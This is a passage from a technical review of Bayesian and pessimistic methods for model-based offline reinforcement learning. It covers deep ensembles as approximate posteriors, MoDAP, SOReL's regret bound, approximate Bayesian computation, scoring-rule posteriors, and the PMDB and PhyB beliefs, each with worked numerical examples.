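The loss above contains no prior, and weighting the networks equally makes sense only if they are samples from the posterior. A model's posterior probability then determines how often it appears in the ensemble, so weighting the networks by likelihood would count the data twice. If the N networks were instead a list of candidate models, Bayes' rule would give almost all the weight to one of them. For example, if one network gives each of 100,000 transitions a density 0.1 per cent higher than another does, the ratio of their likelihoods is 1.001^100,000, or about 10⁴³.

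Whether networks trained from different random starts are samples from the posterior depends on how those starts affect the trained networks. A model with two parameters illustrates this. Suppose action 1 changes a robot's speed by p on average and action 2 changes it by q, with noise of variance 1. The prior for both p and q is a standard normal distribution. The dataset D contains ten uses of action 1, with an average change of 0.8, and none of action 2. The exact posterior for p has a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and the posterior for q is the same as the prior.

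If each member of an ensemble draws its starting p and q from the prior and then minimises squared error by gradient descent, every member ends with p = 0.8. No transition involves q, so each member keeps its random starting value. The ensemble therefore matches the posterior exactly for the untried action but has no spread for the tried one. The match depends on q keeping the starting values drawn from the prior. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would eventually pull q to zero in every member and remove the disagreement about the untried action.

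*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) makes the prior explicit by building each ensemble member as the sum of a trainable network and a random network that stays fixed. A similar change makes the ensemble in the two-parameter example exact. Each member is trained on the ten outcomes plus its own random noise of variance 1, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from its starting values, so its final p and q are a true draw from the posterior. Fellows and colleagues call their ensemble a randomised-prior ensemble, but the training they describe differs between members only in the starting parameters.

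Real networks depart further from the example because their training can end at many different solutions. The share of ensemble members that reach each solution depends on how many random starts lead there, not on its posterior probability. The members also share an architecture, which is part of the prior. Suppose a robot moves 10 cm per step along a corridor, and D contains no data from near the wall at the end. All the networks learn that a step adds 10 cm, and all of them may predict that the robot will pass through the wall. Their predictions there would then agree closely but be wrong. Random starts give the networks different initial functions, but they don't ensure that any network will learn to predict a wall.

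The literature supports a limited version of the Bayesian reading of ensembles. Ni and colleagues defend this reading by citing work from 2019 and 2020, which found that separately trained networks reach different peaks of the posterior, whereas simpler approximations stay near one. When Izmailov and colleagues compared ensembles with their compute-intensive sampler, the ensembles' predictions clearly differed from the sampler's but were closer to them than those of standard variational inference. They also found that the sampled posterior predicted surprisingly badly on data unlike the training data, so a better approximation of the posterior might not help an agent in unfamiliar states.

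Other results count against it. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that even infinitely wide networks, trained in the usual way on squared error, don't give samples from a Gaussian process posterior, though they do if each member includes a suitable fixed random function. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) notes that independently trained members can converge on the same function, and adds a term that pushes them apart. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that diversity among the members contributed little to uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data, and that a single larger network could do about as well. Its experiments were mainly on image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to dynamics models, in which small disagreements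 can grow over many steps.

An ensemble can therefore rank actions well from familiar to unfamiliar, as in Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit, and still give the wrong probabilities. The error matters more to a learner that averages over the belief than to one that only needs to know where to be careful. Ni and colleagues respond by using more networks, since they expect the posterior's quality to depend on how diverse the networks are.

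### Training the models to differ

Another response is to make a small ensemble more diverse. In 2024, Choi, Zhao and colleagues, in *Diversification of Adaptive Policy for Effective Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed MoDAP, which trains its models to agree on the dataset and to differ elsewhere. They argue that two models are redundant if they lead the agent to behave in the same way, so they measure diversity on whole trajectories. Let M be the identity of the model, drawn uniformly from the N models, and let τ be a trajectory that the policy produces in it. The mutual information between them is

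I(τ;M) = E[log p(τ|M) − log p(τ)], where p(τ) = (1/N) Σ_m p(τ|m).

Both p(τ|M) and p(τ) contain the policy's action probabilities. MoDAP uses the same policy in every model, so these cancel in the ratio, leaving only the transition probabilities. I(τ;M) therefore measures how much an observer would learn about the model from watching the trajectory. It is zero if all the models predict the same transition probabilities and reaches its maximum, log N, if every trajectory identifies the model. For example, if two models assign state A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 after a single step, I(τ;M) is 0.07 bits. If they assign 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

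Each model is trained to minimise λL_MI + L_MLE, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. L_MI is the average of log p(τ) − log p(τ|m) over trajectories from model m, so lowering it raises the mutual information. L_MLE is the negative log-likelihood on D, which keeps the models accurate where there are data.

The procedure starts with an ordinary ensemble. For D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, mostly of simulated robot locomotion, Choi and colleagues train seven models and keep the five that predict held-out data best. They then repeat four steps:

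1. Draw a starting state from D and one of the models at random.
2. Let the policy, a recurrent network with a memory of the episode, act in that model for k steps, and store the simulated transitions.
3. Update the policy on a mixture of real and simulated transitions.
4. Update the models with the combined loss.

The models thus keep changing while the policy learns, which takes MoDAP further from Bayes' rule. The final models depend on λ and on which states the policy visited during training, whereas a posterior depends only on the prior and the data. The five models cover more possibilities, but each still has weight 1/5, however implausible the diversity term has made it. They may also be easier to tell apart than the real possibilities are, in which case the policy would learn to commit to one model too early.

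D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. MoDAP averages 74.5 over 12 datasets. EDAC, a pessimistic method that uses 10 or 50 Q-functions and no dynamics model, averages 76.2. RAMBO, which trains its dynamics model to make the policy's value low, averages 67.7. MoDAP has the highest score on only two datasets, but it is within three points of the best on six others.

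MAPLE is the most informative comparison, since it also trains a recurrent policy on an ensemble but does not update the models after their initial training. With 14 models, MAPLE averages 50.1. When both methods started from the same five models, MoDAP scored 54.3 points more on one dataset for half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, and 39.6 more on another. This gap may not come entirely from diversity, because MAPLE also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

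MoDAP does worse on some datasets from NeoRL, a benchmark that uses cautious policies to resemble real-world data collection. On two high-quality datasets for hopper, a one-legged robot, its diversity term was not a substitute for a larger ensemble. With 100 trajectories, MoDAP scored 20.2 using ten models and 37.1 using 40, while imitating the dataset scored 44.4. With 1,000 trajectories, the larger ensemble raised MoDAP's score from 28.5 to 52.4, above the 43.1 for imitation but below the 76.6 for CQL, a pessimistic method.

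### Bounding regret by the posterior's error

Choi and colleagues judge their models by how well the resulting policies score in the true environment, but an offline learner can't observe those scores. Fellows and colleagues want to know beforehand whether a posterior is good enough. Their method, SOReL (safe offline reinforcement learning), trains an ensemble in the ordinary way and then trains a recurrent policy to maximise the average return over the ensemble.

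Let T* be the true model, π* its optimal policy and π_b the policy that is Bayes-optimal for the posterior. The regret is the return that the agent loses by not knowing T*:

Regret = J(π*,T*) − J(π_b,T*).

The posterior information loss (PIL) of a policy π is the average divergence between the true model and the models in the posterior:

I_π = Σ_i w_i E_{(s,a)~ρ_π} [KL(T*(·|s,a) ‖ T_i(·|s,a))],

where the distributions cover the reward as well as the next state. The average is over ρ_π, the states and actions that π visits in the true environment. Fellows and colleagues define ρ_π by a two-stage random draw, which works out to giving step t the weight (1 − γ)γ^t, so errors at early steps count for more. If R_max is the largest possible regret, (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), their first theorem states that

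Regret ≤ 2R_max × sup_π √(1 − exp(−I_π/(1 − γ))).

The proof has four steps. First, π_b does at least as well as π* on average over the posterior, so it can do worse in the true environment only if the return predicted by the posterior is wrong for at least one of them. The regret is therefore at most twice the largest such error over all policies. Second, the error in each expected reward is at most r_max − r_min times the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of histories. Third, a standard inequality bounds that distance by √(1 − e^(−KL)). Fourth, the KL divergence between the distributions of histories is the sum of the divergences at each step, and the discounted average of these sums is at most I_π/(1 − γ).

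The bound is useful only when the posterior is very accurate. Regret can't exceed R_max, so the theorem adds nothing unless I_π is below about 0.29 × (1 − γ), or 0.0029 when γ = 0.99. For a normal distribution over a single quantity, this means the error in the mean must be less than 8 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. To guarantee a regret of at most a tenth of R_max, I_π must be at most about 0.000025. Because the bound takes a supremum over policies, I_π must be this small for every policy, including those that lead straight to states where D has no data.

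If the true model and the ensemble are normal distributions with the same known variances, the PIL splits into two parts:

I_π = (squared error of the ensemble's mean) + (variance of the members around that mean),

each divided by twice the noise variance and averaged over ρ_π. Suppose the true mean is 1.0, two members predict 1.1 and 1.3, and the noise has standard deviation 0.2. The ensemble's mean is 1.2, so the error part is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, the variance part is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125, and the PIL is 0.625.

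Fellows and colleagues recommend choosing the model's settings so that the PIL is small and its two parts are about equal. If the truth were another draw from the posterior, its expected squared distance from the posterior mean would equal the posterior variance. An error part much larger than the variance part means that the members make similar but wrong predictions. This happens in the corridor example, but the check can detect it only where there are data. Fellows and colleagues estimate both parts on a tenth of D held out from training. That gives an average over the dataset's states, while the theorem uses a maximum over all policies, so a small measured PIL doesn't establish that the bound is small.

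The second theorem shows that, for a model with d parameters and a dataset of N transitions, the expected regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/((1 − γ)N)) once N is large relative to d/(1 − γ), so four times as much data halves it. The bound stays flat until then. The theorem assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true environment exactly. If none does, part of the bound remains however much data there is. The theorem also assumes that the data have the coverage that ρ_π requires and that the networks have smooth activation functions, whereas the experiments use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

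### Predicting returns before deployment

SOReL also uses the posterior to predict a policy's return. It runs the policy in models drawn from the ensemble and takes the median return as its estimate. The spread of returns is a sign of how reliable that estimate is. Fellows and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because a few models with very high or very low returns hardly affect it.

They tested this on two simple control problems and three simulated robots, with datasets of increasing size. They collected the data themselves and included poor, medium and expert behaviour, which they consider necessary when the prior contains no knowledge of the environment. They compared this with fitted Q-evaluation, a common method that estimates a policy's return by learning its Q-function from D. To make the comparison fair, they erased the policy's memory at every step.

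| Robot | Average error of SOReL's estimate | Average error of fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 120 | 470 |
| Hopper | 70 | 550 |

The half-cheetah figures include only the dataset sizes at which the two parts of the PIL were close to each other. The two parts were not close on small half-cheetah datasets, which was a correct sign that the estimate was unreliable. On hopper, the two parts matched, but the spread of predicted returns stayed wide even with more data. When SOReL's estimates were wrong on small datasets, they were usually too low, which is safer than too high.

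The estimates can also help choose between versions of a policy. Across different training settings, the correlation between predicted and actual return was 0.93 for half-cheetah and 0.70 for hopper. Fellows and colleagues applied the same idea to four existing offline algorithms and found a strong, statistically significant positive correlation in 18 of 28 cases. But for MOReL, a pessimistic model-based algorithm, the correlation was −0.53 on one dataset for walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, so choosing the policy with the highest predicted return would tend to select a worse one.

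To save computation, Fellows and colleagues kept the dynamics model's settings fixed in the SOReL experiments and tuned only the policy's training. The experiments therefore test the PIL as a warning sign, not as a way to choose the model. The breadth of the datasets used also matters. D4RL's datasets are narrower, and Fellows and colleagues accept that methods designed for such benchmarks can outperform SOReL on them.

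### What stays fixed

SOReL's training on the dataset sets the parameters φ_i of every network and the starting weights w_i = 1/N. These don't change while the policy trains, because the simulated transitions come from the networks and contain no new evidence about the environment. They also stay fixed at deployment, so the agent can adapt only through the policy's memory, as in the method of Ni and colleagues. MoDAP changes the φ_i during policy training without using new observations, and they are fixed by the time the agent acts.

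Fixing the networks makes the problem manageable, because the learner doesn't have to retrain them after every real step or prepare a policy for every possible result of the retraining. But the agent can then choose only among the models it started with. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and an untried one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. Three networks estimate that probability as 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. After 100 tries and 30 rewards, an agent that started from Beta(1,1) and kept counting would estimate it as 0.30 and return to the familiar action. An agent that reweights the three networks puts almost all its weight on 0.6, the closest to the true value. It therefore keeps choosing the untried action and loses 0.2 per step on average for as long as it acts.

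## How can beliefs be updated without an explicit likelihood?

The networks in the last section output a normal distribution, so the learner can compute the density of every recorded next state. But a normal distribution has only one peak. If a ball hits the edge of a step and bounces either 10 cm to the left or 10 cm to the right, a normal distribution fitted to these outcomes peaks between them, where the ball never lands. A simulator of the collision can reproduce both outcomes, and so can a neural network that takes random noise as an extra input. However, the learner usually can't compute the density that such a model gives to an outcome.

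### Two meanings of "implicit likelihood"

A simulator G takes a state, an action and random numbers z, and returns a next state. Its transition probabilities are

T(s'|s,a) = ∫ δ(s' − G(s,a,z)) p(z) dz,

where δ picks out the runs that end exactly in s'. *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) uses the term "implicit likelihood" for an integral of this kind. To evaluate it, the learner would have to find every z that leads to s'. As *GenSBI* (2026) puts it, the distribution exists only as a sampling procedure. Statisticians often call inference with such models "likelihood-free", but *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (2019) considers this a misnomer, because most methods try to estimate the likelihood that they can't compute.

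Recent work on offline reinforcement learning uses the phrase differently. Lin and colleagues apply it to methods that infer a belief without using the density of the recorded transitions. Their own method scores each model by its agreement with the current value estimates and treats exp(−β × score) as a likelihood. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) reweights the belief by a factor that depends on the policy. Such methods replace the density even when it is easy to compute, so that the weights reflect something other than fit to the data.

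A simulator has a true likelihood, so there is a standard posterior to approximate. A score need not correspond to any density, and when it doesn't, the updating formula itself defines the posterior. In both cases, "exact" usually describes the formula, not the computed weights, which depend on a limited number of simulations and candidate models.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) replaces the likelihood with a comparison between real and simulated data. Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis (2013), in *ABC Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to reinforcement learning. Their procedure has four steps:

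1. Draw a model from the prior.
2. Run the policy that collected the real data in this model.
3. Summarise the real and the simulated data by a few numbers, called statistics.
4. Keep the model if the two summaries differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

The kept models serve as samples from the posterior. In the earlier example, an action led to A in 8 of 10 tries, and the prior for the probability p of A was flat. ABC draws p between 0 and 1, simulates 10 tries and counts how many lead to A.

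| Tolerance | Accepted counts | Share of draws accepted | Mean of p | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9% | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 7 to 9 | 27% | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 6 to 10 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0 to 10 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.29 |

At zero tolerance, the accepted values are draws from Beta(9,3), the exact posterior. A wider tolerance needs fewer simulations but moves the result towards the prior. Requiring all ten outcomes to match in order would give the same posterior, but ABC would then accept only one draw in 495. The count is a sufficient statistic, which means the order adds no information about p. Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis prove that ABC samples from the true posterior whenever the statistic is sufficient and the tolerance is zero.

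For a positive tolerance ε, they bound the KL divergence between the true and approximate posteriors by ln|A| + 2Lε, where A is the set of possible datasets within the tolerance and L limits how fast a dataset's log-probability changes with the statistic. They state that the divergence goes to zero with ε, but the bound does so only if A shrinks to a single dataset. In the example, 45 orderings share the count of 8, so the bound at zero tolerance is ln 45, or about 3.8, although the actual divergence is zero.

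Even zero tolerance may not help if the statistic is insufficient. Suppose one model gives action 1 an average reward of 0.8 and action 2 an average of 0.2, and another model reverses these values. A policy that picks each action half the time earns 0.5 on average in both models. A learner that compares only this policy's average returns can't tell the models apart, however much data it has, even though the best action is different in each.

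Dimitrakakis and Tziortziotis nevertheless used average return as their statistic, because they cared more about finding a good policy than identifying the model. They kept the first accepted model and planned in it, which makes the method a form of Thompson sampling. They compared it with least-squares policy iteration, which learns a Q-function directly from the data. ABC did significantly better on a pendulum task with six unknown parameters. On a task with seven unknown parameters, where a car must climb a hill, it improved quickly but ended up significantly worse, probably because the data contained little information about where the goal was. The pendulum result is weak evidence that the posterior was accurate, because very different pendulums have similar optimal policies and the prior was centred on the true parameters.

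Unlike Bayes' rule, ABC needs the behaviour policy, because step 2 uses it to choose the actions. If the states are fully observed, an offline learner that doesn't know this policy can instead simulate one next state from each recorded state–action pair.

A harder problem is the number of simulations required. With ten state–action pairs, each tried ten times and each with two possible successors, all ten simulated counts match the observed ones in only about one draw in 26 billion. *ASBI* (2025) notes that the required number of samples grows rapidly with the number of parameters, and describes an alternative that trains a neural network on simulated data to output the posterior. Another difficulty is that many parameter settings of a robot simulator can produce the same trajectories, which gives the posterior many peaks (*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2025). For example, a heavy robot with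 strong motors may move like a light one with weak motors.

In *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS*, Masini, Viscardi and Baccini (2026) checked ABC against an exact posterior in a simulated clinical trial with 48 patients. The only two unknown parameters were the remission rates with and without treatment. Ordinary ABC came close to the exact posterior but kept just 4,936 of 3 million draws. When they re-expressed the rates on a logistic scale with normal priors, it kept 1,355 at the same tolerance.

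Masini and colleagues' method updates 50,000 candidates as each patient's result arrives, and took 23 to 36 minutes in these experiments. Its posteriors were slightly narrower than the exact posterior. They attribute this to processing the patients one at a time, but Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in sequence, so the difference must be approximation error.

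### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, start from a loss instead of a likelihood. Let ℓ_i be the total loss of model i on D, and let the loss scale β be a positive number. They treat the choice of a belief as a decision problem: the belief should have a low expected loss but stay close to the prior. The weights w_i should therefore minimise

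Σ_i w_i βℓ_i + KL(w‖b₀).

Without the KL term, all the weight would go to the model with the lowest loss. To find the minimum, write out the KL divergence and combine the two terms into one logarithm:

Σ_i w_i log[w_i / (b₀(T_i) exp(−βℓ_i))].

Let Z be the sum of b₀(T_i) exp(−βℓ_i) over all models, and let b(T_i) = b₀(T_i) exp(−βℓ_i)/Z. The expression then equals KL(w‖b) − log Z. Since Z doesn't depend on w, and the KL divergence is zero only when w = b, the minimiser is

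b(T_i) ∝ b₀(T_i) exp(−βℓ_i).

This formula gives the generalised posterior. If the loss ℓ_i is the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log T_i(s'|s,a) over the transitions in D, and β = 1, then exp(−ℓ_i) is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues justify the KL divergence term by proving that coherence requires it. Coherence here means that updating on one dataset and then another gives the same belief as updating on both together. They also stress that the result targets whatever parameter minimises the expected loss, so it is not an approximation.

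### Scoring rules

When the dynamics model is a simulator, the learner needs a loss that it can estimate from samples. A scoring rule S(P,y) is a penalty for forecasting the distribution P when the outcome is y. The rule is strictly proper if the true distribution alone minimises the expected penalty. The squared error of the mean prediction is not strictly proper, because it does not depend on the spread of the forecast.

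Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning*, use the energy score,

S(P,y) = 2E‖X − y‖ − E‖X − X'‖,

where X and X' are independent draws from P. The first term penalises draws that land far from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, without which the best forecast would be a single point. The learner can estimate both terms by simulating several next states and averaging the distances.

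In the example with two models, A has probability 0.8 under model 1 and 0.5 under model 2. If p is a model's probability of A, and y is 1 for outcome A and 0 for outcome B, the energy score is 2(p − y)². Over 8 transitions to A and 2 to B, model 1 has a total score of 3.2 and model 2 has a total of 5. With equal prior weights and β = 1, w₁ is 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)), or 0.86, compared with 0.87 under Bayes' rule.

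A scoring-rule posterior does not in general approximate the standard one, as Pacchiardi and Dutta (2021) explain in *Generalized Bayesian Likelihood-Free Inference Using Scoring Rules Estimators*. They also prove that the energy score makes the scoring-rule posterior robust to outliers. Suppose a faulty sensor records a value 100 standard deviations from a model's prediction. Moving a normal prediction one standard deviation towards this value lowers the negative log-likelihood by 99.5 but the energy score by only about 2, so the faulty reading has much less influence on the weights under the energy score.

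Sinha Roy and colleagues add up the scores of the one-step predictions along a trajectory:

ℓ(T) = Σ_t S(T(·|s_t,a_t), s_{t+1}).

They call this sum a prequential score, short for "predictive sequential". Each prediction starts from a recorded state and action, so unlike in ABC, the learner doesn't have to rerun the behaviour policy. The formula therefore suits a fixed dataset, although their agent collects new data after every policy update. Their model is a neural network that takes the state, the action and Gaussian noise, and outputs the change in state.

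### What the loss scale does

The loss scale β sets how strongly the data influence the result relative to the prior. In the example, β = 0.1 gives model 1 a weight of only 0.54, while β = 10 gives model 2 a weight of less than one in ten million.

A change of units changes the weights under the energy score but not under the log loss, where it shifts every model's loss by the same amount. Measuring in centimetres instead of metres makes every energy score 100 times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 100. A robot's state mixes positions, angles and speeds, so the units also determine which of them affects the score most.

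Even with fixed units, there may be no single right β. With n tries, a flat prior and β = 1, the energy-score posterior for p has a standard deviation of about 1/√(4n), or 0.05 for 100 tries, whatever the share of A. For the same 100 tries, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.04 when A's share is 0.8 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Matching these widths would take a β of about 1.6 at a share of 0.8 and about 25 at 0.99.

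*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) argues that the scale β needs calibrating if the posterior is to remain a set of probabilities on which the learner would bet. One approach is to choose β so that the posterior's intervals contain the true parameter at their stated rate over repeated datasets. Sinha Roy and colleagues fix β at 1 because they are interested in the long run, but an offline learner can't wait for more data to correct a badly scaled belief. No choice of β helps with actions that D doesn't cover.

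### Sampling the posterior and its limit

Sinha Roy and colleagues sample network parameters with sequential Monte Carlo, which represents a distribution by a set of weighted parameter settings called particles. After each episode, the algorithm introduces the new data in stages. At each stage it reweights the particles by their scores and moves them with gradient steps plus random noise. When too few particles carry most of the weight, it replaces the unlikely ones with copies of the likely ones.

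The pendulum experiment used 300 particles, generated by adding noise to the last 100 points of a single optimisation run. The particles therefore start near one solution, unlike the networks in a deep ensemble.

The main theorem is that, as the trajectory grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameter setting with the lowest long-run average score, and its shape approaches a normal distribution. If the true environment is among the candidate models, this setting reproduces it. Otherwise, the setting gives the best one-step predictions, as measured by the score.

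The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, data that settle into a stable pattern and a unique best parameter setting. Neural networks violate the last assumption, since swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Sinha Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may have posteriors with several peaks. A follow-up, *Prequential posteriors* (Sinha Roy, Everitt and colleagues, 2025), proves a similar result without assuming that the data settle in this way, and tests the method on time series and weather forecasts. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (Sinha Roy, Robert and Dutta, 2026) addresses small datasets with a prior that pulls most parameters towards zero but leaves large ones nearly unchanged, and also keeps β at 1.

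### Expected Thompson sampling

Ordinary Thompson sampling acts on one draw from the posterior. Sinha Roy and colleagues propose expected Thompson sampling, which draws n models and averages their Q-functions for the current policy:

Q̄(s,a) = (1/n) Σ_i Q_i(s,a).

The agent improves the policy by choosing the action with the highest average Q-value, then recomputes the Q-functions for the new policy and repeats. The error in the Q-function provably shrinks with more improvement steps, episodes and posterior samples if the candidate models include the true environment and the posterior concentrates on it.

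They first tested the method on a chain of five states, with a small reward at one end and a larger one at the other. Over 100 episodes, more samples led to lower total regret. But averaging removes the randomness that makes Thompson sampling explore. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, an agent with one sample per episode first tries the risky action after two episodes on average. With n samples, it tries that action only if more than 60 per cent of them favour model A. The average wait is about 6 episodes for n = 10 and 57 for n = 100. An agent that always takes the safe action collects no evidence about the risky one, so the posterior never concentrates and the guarantee doesn't apply. This is less of a problem in the chain, because every move gives evidence about how often actions misfire.

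On the pendulum, expected Thompson sampling with LSPI learned to balance sooner than LSPI alone, with either a physical simulator or a generative network. On the hopper robot, expected Thompson sampling with a standard policy-gradient method also found good policies sooner than the same method without a model. Updates to the posterior stopped after 15 episodes because it can become too concentrated as data accumulate.

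These comparisons show the benefit of a model more clearly than the benefit of the posterior. The baselines had no model, and neither neural-network experiment included an ensemble or ordinary Thompson sampling. Sinha Roy and colleagues also credit the hopper result to the learned model.

### Comparison with a deep ensemble

| | ABC | Scoring-rule posterior | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each model must provide | Simulated data | Simulated next states | A density |
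| Guarantee | Exact with a sufficient statistic and zero tolerance | Concentrates on the best one-step predictor, if it is unique | None as a posterior under ordinary training |
| Main cost | Rejected simulations | Repeated scoring of the data for every particle | One training run per network |

Sequential Monte Carlo has so far been used with much smaller networks than those in most ensembles. The hopper model has three layers of 20 units, with 800 weights between those layers, compared with 80,000 in the earlier example. Even with this small network, Sinha Roy and colleagues used only 45 particles, because using 100 or 500 took a lot of computation and brought no significant improvement.

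On large datasets, a fixed β soon puts almost all the weight on a few particles, just as weighting an ensemble by likelihood would favour a single network. Weighting the networks equally avoids this, but does not reflect how well each one fits.

The energy score doesn't require sequential Monte Carlo. A learner could use the score to train several generative networks separately, then weight them equally. Its predictions could have two peaks, as for the bouncing ball, and the amount of computation would be closer to that of an ensemble, but the theorem about the posterior would no longer apply.

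## What happens when value estimates shape the belief?

The likelihoods and scoring rules of the last section judge a model by how well it predicts the next state. But a large prediction error may hardly affect the return, while a small one may make a robot fall over. Several offline methods therefore weight the candidate models with the help of the critic, the learned Q-function that estimates the return after each action. For model i, let

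q_i(s,a) = E_{s'~T_i, a'~π}[Q(s',a')]

be the value that the critic gives, on average, to the next state the model predicts. One example runs through this section: at some state–action pair, four equally likely models have values q of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The reward and the discount factor are the same for all four, so the example leaves them out. A learner that averages over the belief uses a next-state value of 5 in its Bellman equation. The methods below use the same four numbers and arrive at anything from 2 to almost 8.

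### All the weight on the worst model

The oldest of these methods is the robust MDP. The learner collects the plausible models in an uncertainty set U and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max_π min_{T∈U} J(π,T).

If U contains the true model with probability 0.9, the minimum is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability. In the example, the robust value is 2. RAMBO (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies this idea to neural networks by replacing the minimum with an adversarial dynamics model that must stay consistent with D.

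A robust MDP can also be written as a belief that gives the worst model a weight of 1 and all the others 0. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe this as a Dirac likelihood in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*. The worst model depends on the policy, so the belief changes whenever the policy does.

One of Guo and colleagues' two objections to robust MDPs is that the objective depends only on the worst model. If two policies both earn 2 in the worst model, the robust objective ranks them equally, even if one earns 3 in all the other models and the other earns 9.

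Their other objection is to uncertainty sets that the learner fixes in advance. Suppose a policy earns 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 in ten equally likely models. It earns at least 2 in nine of them, so a learner that needs a guarantee with probability 0.9 should value the policy at 2. To give that value as its minimum, the set U must leave out the model in which the policy earns 1. If U instead leaves out the model in which the policy earns 10, it still holds 90 per cent of the probability, but the minimum drops to 1. The right model to leave out differs from policy to policy, so a fixed set usually makes the learner more cautious than the 0.9 guarantee requires.

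### The k-th lowest of N models

Another way to be cautious is to subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree. Guo and colleagues argue against this because uncertainty about the dynamics need not reduce the reward. One model may predict that a robot lands slightly to the left and another that it lands slightly to the right, yet the robot may walk on equally well from either spot. The penalty still discourages this action, while a method that compares the values q_i doesn't, because they are equal.

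Their alternative, Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief (PMDB), is a game between two players who take turns:

1. The first player, the agent, observes the state s and chooses an action a.
2. The game draws N candidate next-state distributions independently from the belief b.
3. The second player picks the candidate with the k-th lowest value q.
4. The game draws the next state from that candidate. The agent receives the reward r, and the second player receives −r.

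The second player follows this rule throughout and learns nothing. With k = 1 it always picks the worst candidate, and with k = N the best. The agent's Q-function satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[k-th lowest of q_1(s,a), …, q_N(s,a)],

where the expectation is over the N draws. The experiments use N = 10 and k = 2, with a uniform belief over an ensemble. With these settings, the second-lowest draw in the running example is 2 with probability 0.76, 4 with probability 0.23 and 6 with probability 0.01, so the average is 2.51.

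Always picking a low draw has the same effect as drawing once from a more pessimistic belief. Let F(q) be the share of the belief on models with values below q. For a model with value q to come k-th, k − 1 of the other draws must fall below it and N − k above it. The pessimistic belief is therefore

b̃(T) ∝ b(T) × F(q_T)^(k−1) × [1 − F(q_T)]^(N−k).

The factor that multiplies b(T) acts as a likelihood. It peaks at the quantile (k − 1)/(N − 1), which is one ninth for N = 10 and k = 2. After rescaling, it multiplies the weight of a model at that quantile by 3.9 and the weight of a median model by 0.18. Models at the very bottom also lose almost all their weight, because with k = 2 another draw must be worse, so PMDB concentrates on models that are bad but not the worst.

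Guo and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose transition model is the mean transition model under b̃, and that repeatedly applying the Bellman equation converges for every N and k. It converges because if none of the N values changes by more than some amount, neither does the k-th lowest. The resulting Q-values rise with k and fall with N, so the two settings control the degree of pessimism predictably. N = k = 1 gives the plain average over the belief. As N grows with k/N fixed, the belief shrinks to a single quantile, and the game becomes a robust MDP whose uncertainty set adapts to the policy.

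The second player chooses a model again at every step, which can make the game harsher than any of the candidate models. Suppose a robot must cross two stretches of ground and earns 1 for each one it crosses. Model 1 predicts that it always fails on the first stretch and succeeds on the second, and model 2 predicts the reverse. The robot's return is 1 whichever model is true. But with N = 10 and k = 2, there is about a 99 per cent chance on each stretch that the second player can pick the model that predicts failure there, so the game's average return is 0.02.

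None of these theorems relates the return in the game to the true return. In most of the experiments, the game's return was somewhat below the true one, but Guo and colleagues found an exception when they varied k on a medium-quality dataset for the hopper robot. With k = 2, the normalised return was 105 in the game and 107 in the real task. With k = 3, it was 107 in the game but 91 in the real task, with large differences between runs. A belief can therefore be pessimistic about every step and still overestimate the policy's return if all the models share an error.

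The pessimism also does not confine the policy to the dataset. During training, the models' disagreement on the states and actions that the policy visited first fell sharply, then rose slowly as the Q-values rose. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policy first moves towards the data and later moves away from it, relying on the models to generalise.

### A weighted average of the lowest values

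PMDB uses one candidate from each set of N and discards the rest. Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief (PhyB), the method of Lin, Wang and Zheng, keeps the k candidates with the lowest values and averages over them. The weights minimise

Σ_i w_i q_i + λ Σ_i w_i log w_i,

subject to adding up to 1. The first term alone would put all the weight on the lowest value. The second term is smallest when the weights are equal, and λ sets its importance. Setting the derivative with respect to each w_i to the same constant gives q_i + λ log w_i = constant, and therefore

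w_i ∝ exp(−q_i/λ).

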